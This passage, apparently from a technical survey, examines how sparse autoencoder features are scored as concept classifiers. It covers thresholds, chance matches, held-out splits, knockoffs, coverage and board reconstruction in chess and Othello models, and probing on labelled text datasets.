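Another option is to set the cut-off at a fraction of the feature's maximum activation, as in the board-game work. Simon and Zou scaled every feature by its highest activation on 50,000 proteins, tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and kept the best one for each feature-concept pair. This rule is weak because a single extreme input can move the maximum, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one.

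*Network Dissection* avoids that problem by counting a fixed top share of each unit's activations as firing, but every unit then fires equally often, however common its concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues also used a top share, which they tuned on a small set of neurons. They suspect that no single share works well for all neurons and that reducing activations to yes or no discards useful information. This would explain why scores that use the full activations did somewhat better in their ranking test.

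The score also depends on the task. Locating every pixel of an airplane is much harder than detecting that an image contains one. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a follow-up to *Network Dissection*, describes a unit that responds to airplanes. Its IoU with the airplane regions of images was 9.0%, or an F1 of about 0.17. A threshold on the same unit's peak activation separated images of airplanes from other images with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives classified correctly).

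### Passing by chance

An SAE has thousands of features, and the count uses the best one for each concept. When a concept has few positive examples, that feature may score well by chance.

Consider a feature that has nothing to do with the concept but gives every input a different activation. With many negatives, the share of negatives that a given positive beats is then a random number between 0 and 1, and the AUROC is the average of these numbers over all positives. Suppose there are five. For the average to exceed 0.9, the five shortfalls from 1 must add up to less than 0.5, and the probability of that is

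$$\frac{0.5^5}{5!} \approx 0.00026$$

This probability is tiny for one feature, but among 16,384 such features about four will pass. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 98%. An SAE that had learned nothing would therefore get credit for almost every concept with five positives.

Using more positives quickly solves the problem. The expected number of lucky features among 16,384 is 0.0045 with ten positives and less than one hundred-millionth with twenty.

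Real SAE features are zero on most inputs, which lowers the probability from the 0.00026 calculated for a continuous score. A positive on which the feature is zero ties with every negative on which it is also zero and scores higher than none, so its shortfall is already more than 0.5. With five positives, the feature must therefore fire on all of them to pass. If it fires at random on 1% of inputs, the probability is one in ten billion. If it fires on 12%, the average in Huben's first SAE, the probability is about 0.000025, a tenth of the continuous-score figure. The original 0.00026 still applies only to features that fire on at least half of the inputs.

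This calculation can understate the problem of luck for sparse features because it treats the positives as independent. Five tokens from one paragraph are not independent, since a feature for the paragraph's topic may fire on all five, whatever the concept is. Together they provide little more evidence than a single example.

Testers usually require a minimum number of positives to reduce the risk of high scores by luck. Bau and colleagues dropped concepts with fewer than 10 images, and Simon and Zou kept those with more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 amino acids. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of checks on interpretability claims, sets a stricter minimum of 60 occurrences in the data used for scoring.

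Another safeguard is to run the same count on an untrained SAE. Klotz and colleagues did this with SAEs whose weights were random, and found that the average best F1 rose steadily as the number of features increased from 128 to 4,096, on both sets of images and with both image models. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's before comparing SAEs of different sizes. This probably removes more than chance matches, because an untrained SAE still receives real activations and some of its random directions will pick up part of a concept. Even so, the untrained score is the right baseline for a claim about what training has achieved.

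### Choosing on one set, scoring on another

Luck also inflates the scores of features that are fairly good. Suppose an SAE has fifty features for some concept, each with a true AUROC of 0.85, and the test set is small enough that measured scores are typically off by about 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest of the fifty will score about 0.92. That feature passes the cut-off, but on new data its score would drop back to about 0.85.

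Trying several firing thresholds makes this worse. Simon and Zou had 10,240 features and five thresholds, which gives 51,200 attempts per concept. To correct for this, they split their 50,000 proteins in half, picked the best feature for each concept on one half, and reported its F1 on the other. When counting features, they required a feature-concept pair to exceed an F1 of 0.5 on both halves. This is slightly too strict, since a pair with a true F1 just above 0.5 can easily miss on one half, but it is safer than being too lenient.

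The inputs held back from the SAE's training need a further split, with one part for choosing the feature and the firing threshold and another for the score that goes into the count. If a tester scores 1,024 features on held-back games and reports the best score, the same games have been used both to choose the feature and to test it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applies this rule in the other direction, starting from a feature, picking a concept for it on one part of the data and judging the match on another.

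The same rule applies to choosing an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues choose among methods by AUROC on validation data and only then compute the result on test data. They warn that someone who trained probes on many SAEs and chose the best by its test score could wrongly conclude that SAEs beat simpler methods. Choosing and scoring on the same data inflates the score more when there are fewer positives. The inflation is slight for common concepts and thousands of games, but for rare concepts in text it can decide whether a feature counts as a good classifier.

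### Controlling false discoveries

Statisticians in genetics have long faced the same difficulty when they test thousands of genes for a link to one disease. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses one of their tools, knockoffs, to test which SAE features carry information about whether a film review is positive.

The SAE had 32,768 features and came from a small language model, Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active features and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences. Each feature then got a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the review. A classifier received all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. The statistic for feature $j$ is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's:

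$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

For a feature with no real link to sentiment, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features far below zero is thus an estimate of how many got equally far above zero by luck. The method selects every feature with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest value that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq \tau\}} \leq 0.1$$

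The cut-off was $\tau = 0.158$, which selected 129 features. The rule implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158. On average, no more than a tenth of the features selected this way should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The method doesn't support the claim about the 75%, because it limits mistakes only among the features it selects. If two features carry the same information, the classifier may give all the weight to one of them, and the other then looks useless. The guarantee for the 129 selected features is also weakened because the knockoffs came from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for activations that are often exactly zero.

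A real link to the label is a much lower standard than good classification. With enough data, a feature that is active on 52% of positive reviews and 48% of negative ones could pass a knockoff test, though its AUROC would be close to 0.5. Knockoffs could help remove features that score well by chance before the count, but they can't replace the cut-off.

### More than one cut-off

Even a well-chosen cut-off discards most of what the tester measured. With a cut-off of 0.9, a concept fails whether its best feature has an AUROC of 0.89 or 0.50, the level of random guessing. Huben's best ownership feature, at 0.86, was not counted, although it was clearly related to who owned that corner.

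Changing the cut-off can reverse a comparison. Suppose one SAE has a best score of 0.89 for each of 180 concepts, and another reaches 0.91 for ten concepts and 0.50 for the remaining 170. A cut-off of 0.9 gives the first SAE a count of 0 and the second a count of 10. A cut-off of 0.85 gives them counts of 180 and 10. Bau and colleagues found a stable ordering for their image networks, but stability needs to be checked for each new set of SAEs.

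The count is also unstable when many concepts have best scores near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.9 and thirty concepts have best scores between 0.88 and 0.92, a new random seed or a different sample of test games can shift the count by ten or more without any real change in the features.

The remedy costs nothing, because the tester already has all the scores. A report can give the count at several cut-offs, say 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, or plot it for every cut-off $t$:

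$$N(t) = \left|\left\{\, g \in G : \max_i s(f_i, g) > t \,\right\}\right|$$

Here $s$ is the score the tester has chosen, and $G$ is again the set of concepts that the probes can find. The same curve for the probes shows how much room for improvement there was at each cut-off. For these curves, $G$ should include every concept that the probes can classify clearly better than chance, because dropping concepts whose probes fail at 0.9 would distort the curve at lower cut-offs.

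The curve also yields a single number without any cut-off. A concept whose best score is 0.7 counts at every cut-off from 0 up to 0.7, so it adds exactly 0.7 to the area under the curve. For any score between 0 and 1, that area divided by the number of concepts is the average best score:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\int_0^1 N(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i s(f_i, g)$$

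## Coverage, board reconstruction and other ways to add up the scores

Karvonen and colleagues call the average best score *coverage* when the score is F1. They also proposed *board reconstruction*, which doesn't require one feature to represent a whole concept. Their best chess SAEs reach 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on board reconstruction, so the choice of measure can change how complete the same kind of SAE looks.

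### Two models and about a thousand concepts

The Othello model is the original OthelloGPT from Li and colleagues. The chess model has the same design and was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. It takes each game as text, one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), and 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal.

Karvonen and colleagues wrote code to label three groups of concepts, which they call board state properties. The first covers the 12 kinds of chess piece on each of the 64 squares, or 768 concepts. The second covers the two players' discs on each Othello square, or 128 concepts. The third covers chess strategy, including conditions such as "there is a pin on the board" and, for each square, whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player can legally move there.

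The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the activations after layer 6, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each. For chess, they used only the token just before White's move, so "my knight" always means a white one. They ignored pieces still on their starting squares because those are easy to guess from how far the game has gone.

### Coverage

Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be feature $i$ with its firing threshold set at a fraction $t$ of its maximum activation. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the full list of concepts, then

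$$\text{coverage} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{C}} \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

The best firing threshold was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. (The formula printed in the paper allows a different threshold for every concept, but its text describes one threshold for all of them, as do Cao and colleagues, who reused the code. A single threshold can only give an equal or lower score.)

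Coverage gives partial credit, unlike Huben's count, but it is an average, so it doesn't show how the scores are spread. An SAE with a coverage of 0.5 could have perfect features for half the concepts and none for the rest, or a mediocre feature for every concept. In the first case it would have many good classifiers at a cut-off of 0.9, and in the second it would have none.

### Board reconstruction

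In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the study, Karvonen contrasts this measure with Huben's search for features that have both high precision and high recall for one square. Chess experts remember realistic positions very well, but not random arrangements of pieces. This suggests they remember patterns of pieces, and a model might do the same. A feature for such a pattern could have high precision for each of its squares but low recall.

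The procedure has three steps:

1. On 1,000 games, find every concept for which each feature has a precision of at least 0.95. A feature may have several such concepts or none.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a piece is on a square whenever at least one feature with high precision for that concept fires.
3. Compare the predicted board with the real one, compute F1, and average over all positions.

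For one position, if $P$ is the set of predicted pieces and $A$ the set of actual ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap A|}{|P| + |A|}$$

Suppose there are 20 pieces to recover and the features predict 18, of which 16 are right. The score is 32/38, or 0.84. Empty squares don't count, so an SAE with no high-precision features gets zero.

The post follows one chess feature, number 172, through the first step. When the feature is active at all, a white knight is on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop is on g4 79% of the time. Raising the firing threshold to half the feature's maximum activation increases the bishop's percentage to 98%. The feature therefore contributes one piece to the reconstruction at the lower threshold and two at the higher one. No square is as certain to hold a black pawn. One reader suggested that the feature might respond to a particular chess opening, which would fit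 this pattern.

A simpler summary would be the number of high-precision features. Karvonen points out that this number doesn't measure how much of the board the SAE captures. A thousand features could all respond to the knight on f3. Reconstruction avoids this problem because it also depends on recall. The thousand features would recover one piece and miss the others.

Testing on new games matters too. The lookup-table SAE that Gao and colleagues imagined would have perfect precision on the first thousand games but would help little on the next thousand, because most of those positions are new.

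### The scores

For each measure, Karvonen and colleagues report the best result across all their SAEs, so the coverage and reconstruction figures may come from different SAEs. As a baseline, they trained SAEs on models with the same architecture but random weights.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
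| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs must have learned much of this from the trained models, because they do so badly on the random ones. The SAEs still fall short of the probes, which Karvonen and colleagues take as a sign that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations.

The Othello coverage figures are probably too low. Cao and colleagues found that the scoring code divides the total by 192 concepts even though it leaves the 64 for empty squares out of the total, so no SAE can score above 128/192, or 0.667. If the published figures have this problem, the trained model's 0.52 should be 0.78 and the random model's 0.27 about 0.41. The probes' 0.99 is above the limit, so it can't have come from the same calculation, and the gap between SAEs and probes would be about half the published one. The same mistake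 would matter much less in chess, where "empty" is only one of 13 possible states of a square.

An SAE can match the random-weight model's score of 0.41 without encoding any information about the board. A feature that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. An average Othello position has about 34 discs, or 17 per player, which makes $p$ about 17/64 and F1 about 0.42. Coverage therefore has a floor well above zero when concepts are common. The floor is lower in chess, because a given piece is rarely on a given square. Reconstruction has almost no floor, because a feature that is always on fails the precision test.

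### Why reconstruction is so much higher

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap in chess to the many features that have high precision for a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3.

Suppose the pawn is on e4 in 40% of positions, the knight is on f3 in 30%, and both are there in 15%. A feature that detects the pair perfectly has precision 1 for each piece. Its recall is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375 for the pawn and 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 for the knight, so its F1 scores are 0.55 and 0.67. An SAE made entirely of such features would have coverage of around a half. But its reconstruction could be perfect if other features detected the pawn and the knight in their remaining combinations.

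The two measures also weight concepts differently, with coverage giving every concept the same weight. In a list from the conference slides of Karvonen and colleagues, a black queen on h7 has a best F1 of 0.23 and a white pawn on b6 has 0.99, and both count equally towards the average. In reconstruction, a queen on h7 matters only in the few positions where there is one, or where a feature wrongly predicts one. If SAEs are worse at rare concepts, coverage will be lower for this reason too.

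Combining many features can lower precision, because one wrong firing is enough to put a piece on the board. For example, ten features for the same concept might each have 95 correct firings and 5 false ones. If the correct firings all happen in the same 95 positions but the false ones all happen in different positions, the combined rule is right 95 times and wrong 50 times. Its precision is only 0.66, although every feature passed with a precision of 0.95. The high scores on new games suggest that this isn't a serious problem for the best SAEs.

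The SAE's features capture most of the model's knowledge of the board, but that knowledge is often spread over many features. To find out whether there is a knight on f3, someone has to check a list of features, each of which may also stand for something else. Karvonen says the team inspected some features by hand but did not measure how interpretable they are. An SAE could have a reconstruction score of 0.85 even if nobody could describe many of its features in a sentence.

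### Neurons without an SAE

After submitting the paper, Karvonen ran the same tests directly on the model's own neurons in layer 6. The neurons did surprisingly well, although the SAEs were better at board reconstruction.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained their own chess models and found that the 4,096 neurons in a layer of an ordinary model had a coverage of 0.36 and a reconstruction score of 0.61. Much of an SAE's score can therefore be reached without training an SAE, so plain neurons are a more demanding baseline than an SAE on a random model. In another comparison, an SAE on a smaller model reached a coverage of 0.45, while the neurons of a model with wider layers and a similar total size reached 0.53.

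Their results also show that a change can improve reconstruction without improving coverage. They tested mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several parallel blocks and only some of them run on each token. Replacing the blocks' activation function with ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Coverage barely changed, from 0.424 to 0.418, but reconstruction rose from 0.73 to 0.83. A likely reason is that a neuron that is nearly always active can't have high precision for any piece unless the firing threshold is high.

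It's less clear how well the measures separate SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces a design that trains nested groups of features and compares it with four others on the chess model. Neither measure separated the five designs much when L0 was 150 or less. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Othello at L0 values between 184 and 260, where reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Differences between designs may be larger when more features are active, but the two studies also used different games and different sets of designs.

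### Pins, checks and en passant

Averages over the whole board say little about strategic concepts, which Karvonen and colleagues scored separately. These are some of their chess results, with the coverage for a random model in the last column:

| Concept | Linear probe F1 | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
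| The player can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| There is a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

En passant is the most impressive result here. This pawn capture is legal only immediately after the opponent moves a pawn two squares, so it is rare, and the SAE on the random model has no useful feature for it. Check is easier because chess notation marks it with a plus sign. The 0.96 for having a queen means much less, because the SAE on the random model gets 0.93. Players usually have a queen until late in the game, so a feature that is always on would score well.

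Even the probes do badly on pins and forks, so most of the shortfall there may not come from the SAE. The ability to give check is a better example of something the SAE failed to capture, because a probe reaches 0.93 while the best SAE feature is hardly better than the best one from a random model.

In the last three rows, coverage is higher than reconstruction, the reverse of the pattern for pieces. A feature with an F1 of 0.54 adds 0.54 to coverage, but it adds nothing to reconstruction unless its precision reaches 0.95. Few features reach that precision for the ability to give check.

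The same results include a row for the positions of chess pieces, with scores of 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage. Elsewhere, the paper gives higher scores of 0.85 and 0.48, and it doesn't explain the difference. Small differences between scores from separate runs therefore deserve some caution.

### Counting explained features

Coverage, reconstruction and Huben's count all start from a list of concepts. One can also start from the features and count how many have an explanation. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) did this for a 6-layer model that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board.

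Zhang trained an SAE with 8,192 features on each layer and described every position with about 700 yes/no facts, including who owns each square, which discs the last move flipped, and the most recent moves. For each feature, Zhang then fitted a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about these facts that ends in a prediction of whether the feature fires. Zhang limited the trees to a depth of ten questions and kept the shallowest one with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one if none reached that score. This F1 treats the feature's firing as the truth and the tree's output as the prediction, the reverse of coverage, which uses features to predict facts about the board.

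The results for the SAEs, with the percentages at 0.90 worked out from Zhang's counts, were:

| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | Share above 0.99 | Share above 0.90 | Distinct rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 617 | 221 | 35.8% | 50% | 312 |
| 2 | 714 | 201 | 28.2% | 61% | 517 |
| 3 | 663 | 137 | 20.7% | 64% | 574 |
| 4 | 351 | 54 | 15.4% | 64% | 310 |
| 5 | 460 | 47 | 10.2% | 59% | 361 |
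| 6 | 4,108 | 280 | 6.8% | 43% | 3,452 |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple features and later ones hold complex representations. The share of features scoring above 0.99 falls at every layer, but the share above 0.90 rises at first and is still higher in layer 5 than in layer 1. The steady decline therefore depends on a very strict cut-off. Zhang also trained transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate the computation inside a layer. Their share above 0.99 fell from 58.1% to 1.8%, but their share above 0.90 fell from 85% to 49% by layer 4 and then rose to 71%. Zhang's interpretation may still be right, because many of the good fits in the last layer come from deep trees that a person would struggle to follow.

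Many of the simple rules are less interesting than they sound. All four SAE features that Zhang presents as case studies fire as long as neither player has moved to one or two particular squares. In Othello this is the same as those squares being empty, the easy concept that all nine good classifiers Huben found in the first SAE detect.

An F1 of 0.99 is also easier to reach here than it looks, because Zhang used equal numbers of positions where the feature fires and where it doesn't. Suppose a rule catches every firing and is wrong on 2% of the other positions. Its F1 is 0.99 in a balanced sample. The average first-layer feature fires on about 5% of tokens, and the same rule has a precision of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.84 at that rate.

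A feature without a good rule may still be meaningful, since the right fact may be missing from the 700. To test this, Zhang fitted random forests, which combine 100 trees. For 20% of SAE features, neither a forest nor a single tree reached 0.9, which Zhang attributes to missing facts. That seems plausible, but the test can't distinguish a missing fact from a feature with no simple meaning. In this comparison, 70% of the SAE features pass 0.9 with both methods, but the thesis doesn't reconcile this with the layer-by-layer counts, where only 50% exceed 0.9 with a single tree.

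### What the denominators hide

Layer 6 has the most well-explained features of any layer, 280, but also the lowest share, because it has more than 4,000 features to explain. Its ranking therefore depends on whether one divides the count by the number of features.

The share of high-scoring features also depends on which features are counted. In layer 4, 532 of the 8,192 features ever fire, and Zhang analysed the 351 that had at least three examples each of firing and not firing. The 54 features above 0.99 are 15.4% of those analysed, 10.2% of those that fire, and 0.7% of the whole SAE. It makes sense to leave out features that never fire, since there is nothing to explain, but excluding the rarest ones is harder to justify when the question is how much of the SAE a person can understand.

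A share of features can also include the same discovery many times. The 617 features analysed in layer 1 have only 312 distinct rules between them, and one transcoder feature for a nearly full board has 29 duplicates. In a five-day student project on one of the chess SAEs, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that all passed as classifiers for "the player is in check", though many respond only to some checks. These features add 30 successes to a count by feature but only one to a count by concept. Simon and Zou's protein features show the same effect on a larger scale.

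Counting by concept hides the opposite problem. It takes no notice of features that match nothing on the list, so an SAE with a good classifier for every concept gets full marks even if its other 8,000 features are noise. The measures therefore respond differently to the same change in an SAE:

| Change to the SAE | Concepts with a good classifier | Board reconstruction | Share of features explained |
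|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of a well-explained feature | No change | No change | Rises |
| A thousand features that fire at random | Almost no change | Almost no change | Falls |
| One good classifier replaced by five narrow ones with simple rules | Falls by one | Almost no change | Rises |

The last row assumes that the five features together fire in the same positions as the original, and that none of them passes the cut-off alone. Replacing the original with these five would be a loss for someone who wants a single feature to monitor or change, but would make little difference for reading the board from the features.

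## Scoring features on concepts in text

Code can label every square of a game board, but no program can reliably detect clickbait headlines or questions about someone's beliefs, so testers who work with text get most of their labels from less dependable sources. A text also has many tokens but often only one label, so the tester has to reduce a feature's activations on those tokens to one number before scoring it.

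Many studies of text also measure something different from what Huben measures. A count of good classifiers depends on whether *one* feature matches a concept, whereas some of the best-known results are about whether *many* features together classify better than standard methods. Features that each cover part of a concept can together classify it perfectly even if none of them counts as a good classifier. Conversely, a single feature that matches a concept perfectly counts even if a linear probe is also perfect and the SAE has no advantage as a classifier.

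### Where the labels come from

The easiest method is to search for a string of characters. This works well for Arabic script but badly for words with several meanings. Templeton and colleagues searched a large body of text for the names of chemical elements to estimate how common each one was, and the search for "lead" also matched unrelated uses, such as the verb. The error did little harm because they needed only a rough frequency, but it would matter more in the labels for a concept. If only a tenth of the occurrences of "lead" refer to the metal, a feature that detects the metal perfectly has a recall of 0.1 against labels produced by the search.

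Most testers reuse datasets that other people labelled for other purposes. One is CoLA, a set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that seems to fire on ungrammatical text but has an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA. When they looked at the sentences where the feature and the label disagreed, many of the labels looked wrong, such as "grammatical" for "An example of these substances be tobacco". They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label 25% of the time. On those disputed sentences, the single feature did better than a probe on 128 features, which did much better than logistic regression on the model's activations.

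The language models may have made mistakes of their own, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check. But even 13% is enough to make a count unreliable. In a balanced dataset with 13% of the labels flipped at random, a perfect feature has an AUROC of 0.87, and with 25% flipped it has 0.75. No feature could reliably pass a cut-off of 0.9. A linear probe would fail too, so Huben's procedure would at least drop the concept from the denominator.

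That safeguard doesn't help when the labels are right but the positive and negative texts differ in some other way. Kantamneni and colleagues found one feature with an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of three news topics. Each article has only one topic, so a feature that responds to content could hardly separate all three from the rest. They attributed the result to text length. In another dataset, ChatGPT's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and a feature that fires mainly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe can use the same shortcuts, so these concepts would stay in the denominator and the feature might get credit for them.

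Language models can also supply labels directly. For each of several features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text at about 1,000 activations matched the feature's description. These ratings give an estimate of precision. They found recall harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, including texts on which the feature does not activate, and they knew of no way to generate one.

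Model-written descriptions of features can also be wrong. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature separates Italian places from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description is "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for Italy would not find it.

### From tokens to texts

A feature has a separate activation on each token, while a label such as "this review is positive" applies to the whole text. Testers therefore pool the activations, which means combining them into one number per text. They can use the last token's activation, or the mean, maximum or sum of the activations.

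The choice can decide whether a feature looks good or bad. The table below gives invented activations for two features, each on two 128-token texts, one where its concept is present and one where it is absent. The "living room" feature has an activation of 10 on a single token in the middle of the first text and 0.1 on every token of the second. The French feature has an activation of 2 on 100 tokens of a French text, including the last, and 3 on each token of a four-token French quotation in the middle of an English text.

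| Pooling | Mentions a living room | Unrelated text | French text | English text with a French quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.09 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 12.8 | 200 | 12 |

Maximum pooling is the only method that ranks the first pair correctly and the only one that gets the second pair wrong. It suits things that a text may mention only once, while mean pooling suits properties present throughout a text, such as its language.

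Maximum pooling also gets less reliable as texts get longer. Suppose a feature fires wrongly on 1% of tokens, independently for each token. The chance of at least one false firing in a negative text of 128 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or 72%, and one is enough to misclassify the text if the firing threshold is zero. In practice false firings cluster, which reduces the problem, but a feature's score on whole texts can still differ greatly from its score on individual tokens.

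The advantage of using the last token is that the model has processed all the text before it. However, the model may no longer represent the concept there, and the final character may be an artifact of the dataset, as with the full stops in the ChatGPT texts.

### Looking for the chemical elements

Templeton and colleagues avoided pooling by checking whether their SAEs had a feature for each member of a category. They tested four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), each with 100 to 200 members, and chose names that are single words with few other common meanings.

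For each name, the researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt containing it and found the five features with the highest activations on the final token. Sonnet then described what each feature responds to. A human rater judged whether any description identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

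This is looser than a test of classifiers because it involves no negative examples and a feature for only part of a concept can pass, so a passing feature may have poor precision or recall. It is stricter in one way, because a feature that works perfectly fails if its description is wrong, as the description of the Italian feature was.

Larger SAEs had features for more of the concepts, but even the largest lacked features for some. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the SAE with 34 million features.

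Whether a word had a feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fired. About 12 million features fired in the largest SAE, so a concept had a 50% chance there if it appeared a little less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion features that fire.

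The result means that any count on text depends heavily on which concepts are on the list. With the same SAE, a tester who picks common elements will find features for nearly all of them, while one who picks rare elements will find few. Counts on the board games are less affected because their lists include every square.

### Probe loss

Gao and colleagues turned the search for expected features into a number that needs no human rater. For each of their 61 datasets, they fitted a tiny classifier to every feature separately and kept the best result:

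$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(w z_i+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent, and $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ before the SAE sets the weaker features to zero. The function $\sigma$ converts $w z_i + b$ into a probability between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 if the classifier always gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if it always gives 50%. The *probe loss* is the average of the best loss on each of the 61 datasets, so it has no cut-off and is closer to coverage than to Huben's count.

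It is also more lenient than a count of features that fire on the concept. The weight $w$ can be negative, so a feature can score well by being inactive when the concept is present. In the data of Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, the best feature for "this historical figure is male" responds to references to women. Its AUROC is 0.892 after the classifier reverses the order of the activations, but would be about 0.11 with the raw activations.

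Using $z_i$ instead of the final activation also means that the probe loss does not depend on whether a feature fires. Because the SAE keeps only the strongest features, a feature with a fairly high $z_i$ on every French text may fire on only half of them, and the probe loss would not penalize it for the misses.

In SAEs for GPT-2 small, probe loss generally improved as the total number of features increased. As the number of features active at a time increased, probe loss first improved and then got worse, as it had by 512 active features, close to the 768 dimensions of the model's activations. In SAEs for GPT-4, probe loss improved throughout training, although the training used no labels, and SAE features scored better than single entries of the activation vector. This is good evidence that training an SAE brings expected concepts closer to single features. The improvement with more total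 features is weaker evidence, because the best of many features tends to beat the best of a few even in an untrained SAE, as Klotz and colleagues found with images.

### Sparse probing

SAEBench includes a test called sparse probing, which allows a classifier to use a small number of features, $k$. Karvonen and colleagues took 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets that cover people's professions, product reviews, the language of a text, programming languages and news topics. They cut every text to 128 tokens and, for each task, did the following:

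1. Run 4,000 training texts through the SAE and average each feature's activation over the tokens of each text.
2. Pick the $k$ features whose average differs most between positive and negative texts.
3. Fit logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those $k$ features.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

They tried mean and maximum pooling and kept the mean because it was slightly more accurate, as one would expect for tasks about whole texts. For code, they skipped the first 150 characters of each file as a crude way to avoid licence notices, which could reveal the programming language or the source.

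They report results for $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 but concentrate on $k = 1$, because a person reading the features would like each concept to have its own. With $k = 1$, the test is the one most similar to Huben's count on ordinary text, except that step 2 picks the feature with the biggest difference in average activation instead of the one with the best score. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 on half the positive texts and a tenth of the negative ones, and 0 on the rest, so its averages are 5 and 1. Another has an activation of 2 on every positive text and 0 on every negative one, so its averages are 2 and 0. The test picks the first because its difference is larger, and gets an accuracy of 70% on balanced data, although the second would have classified every text correctly.

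A rise in accuracy from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ may therefore mean that the concept is split between two features, or only that the test picked the wrong feature first. Scoring every feature, as Huben did, removes this ambiguity but takes more computation.

SAEs score clearly higher on this test than single entries of the activation vector, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Differences between SAEs are small and noisy. Korznikov and colleagues got similar accuracy from SAEs with partly random weights, so a good score alone is weak evidence that training found the concepts.

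Larger SAEs did better on probe loss, but they do not consistently do better on this test. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with more features always did worse in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B and had mixed results in later layers. The two tests differ in their models, tasks and ways of choosing a feature, so the disagreement doesn't show that either trend is wrong. But a larger SAE will not necessarily match more concepts on a given list.

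A larger version of the test uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. As Chanin describes it, the test fits logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and reports AUROC and F1 as well as accuracy. The tasks range from grammar and logical entailment to the borough of a New York address. Twenty-one of them concern common two-word terms, such as "living room", "credit card" and "blood pressure", which a string search could label and a single feature can easily match.

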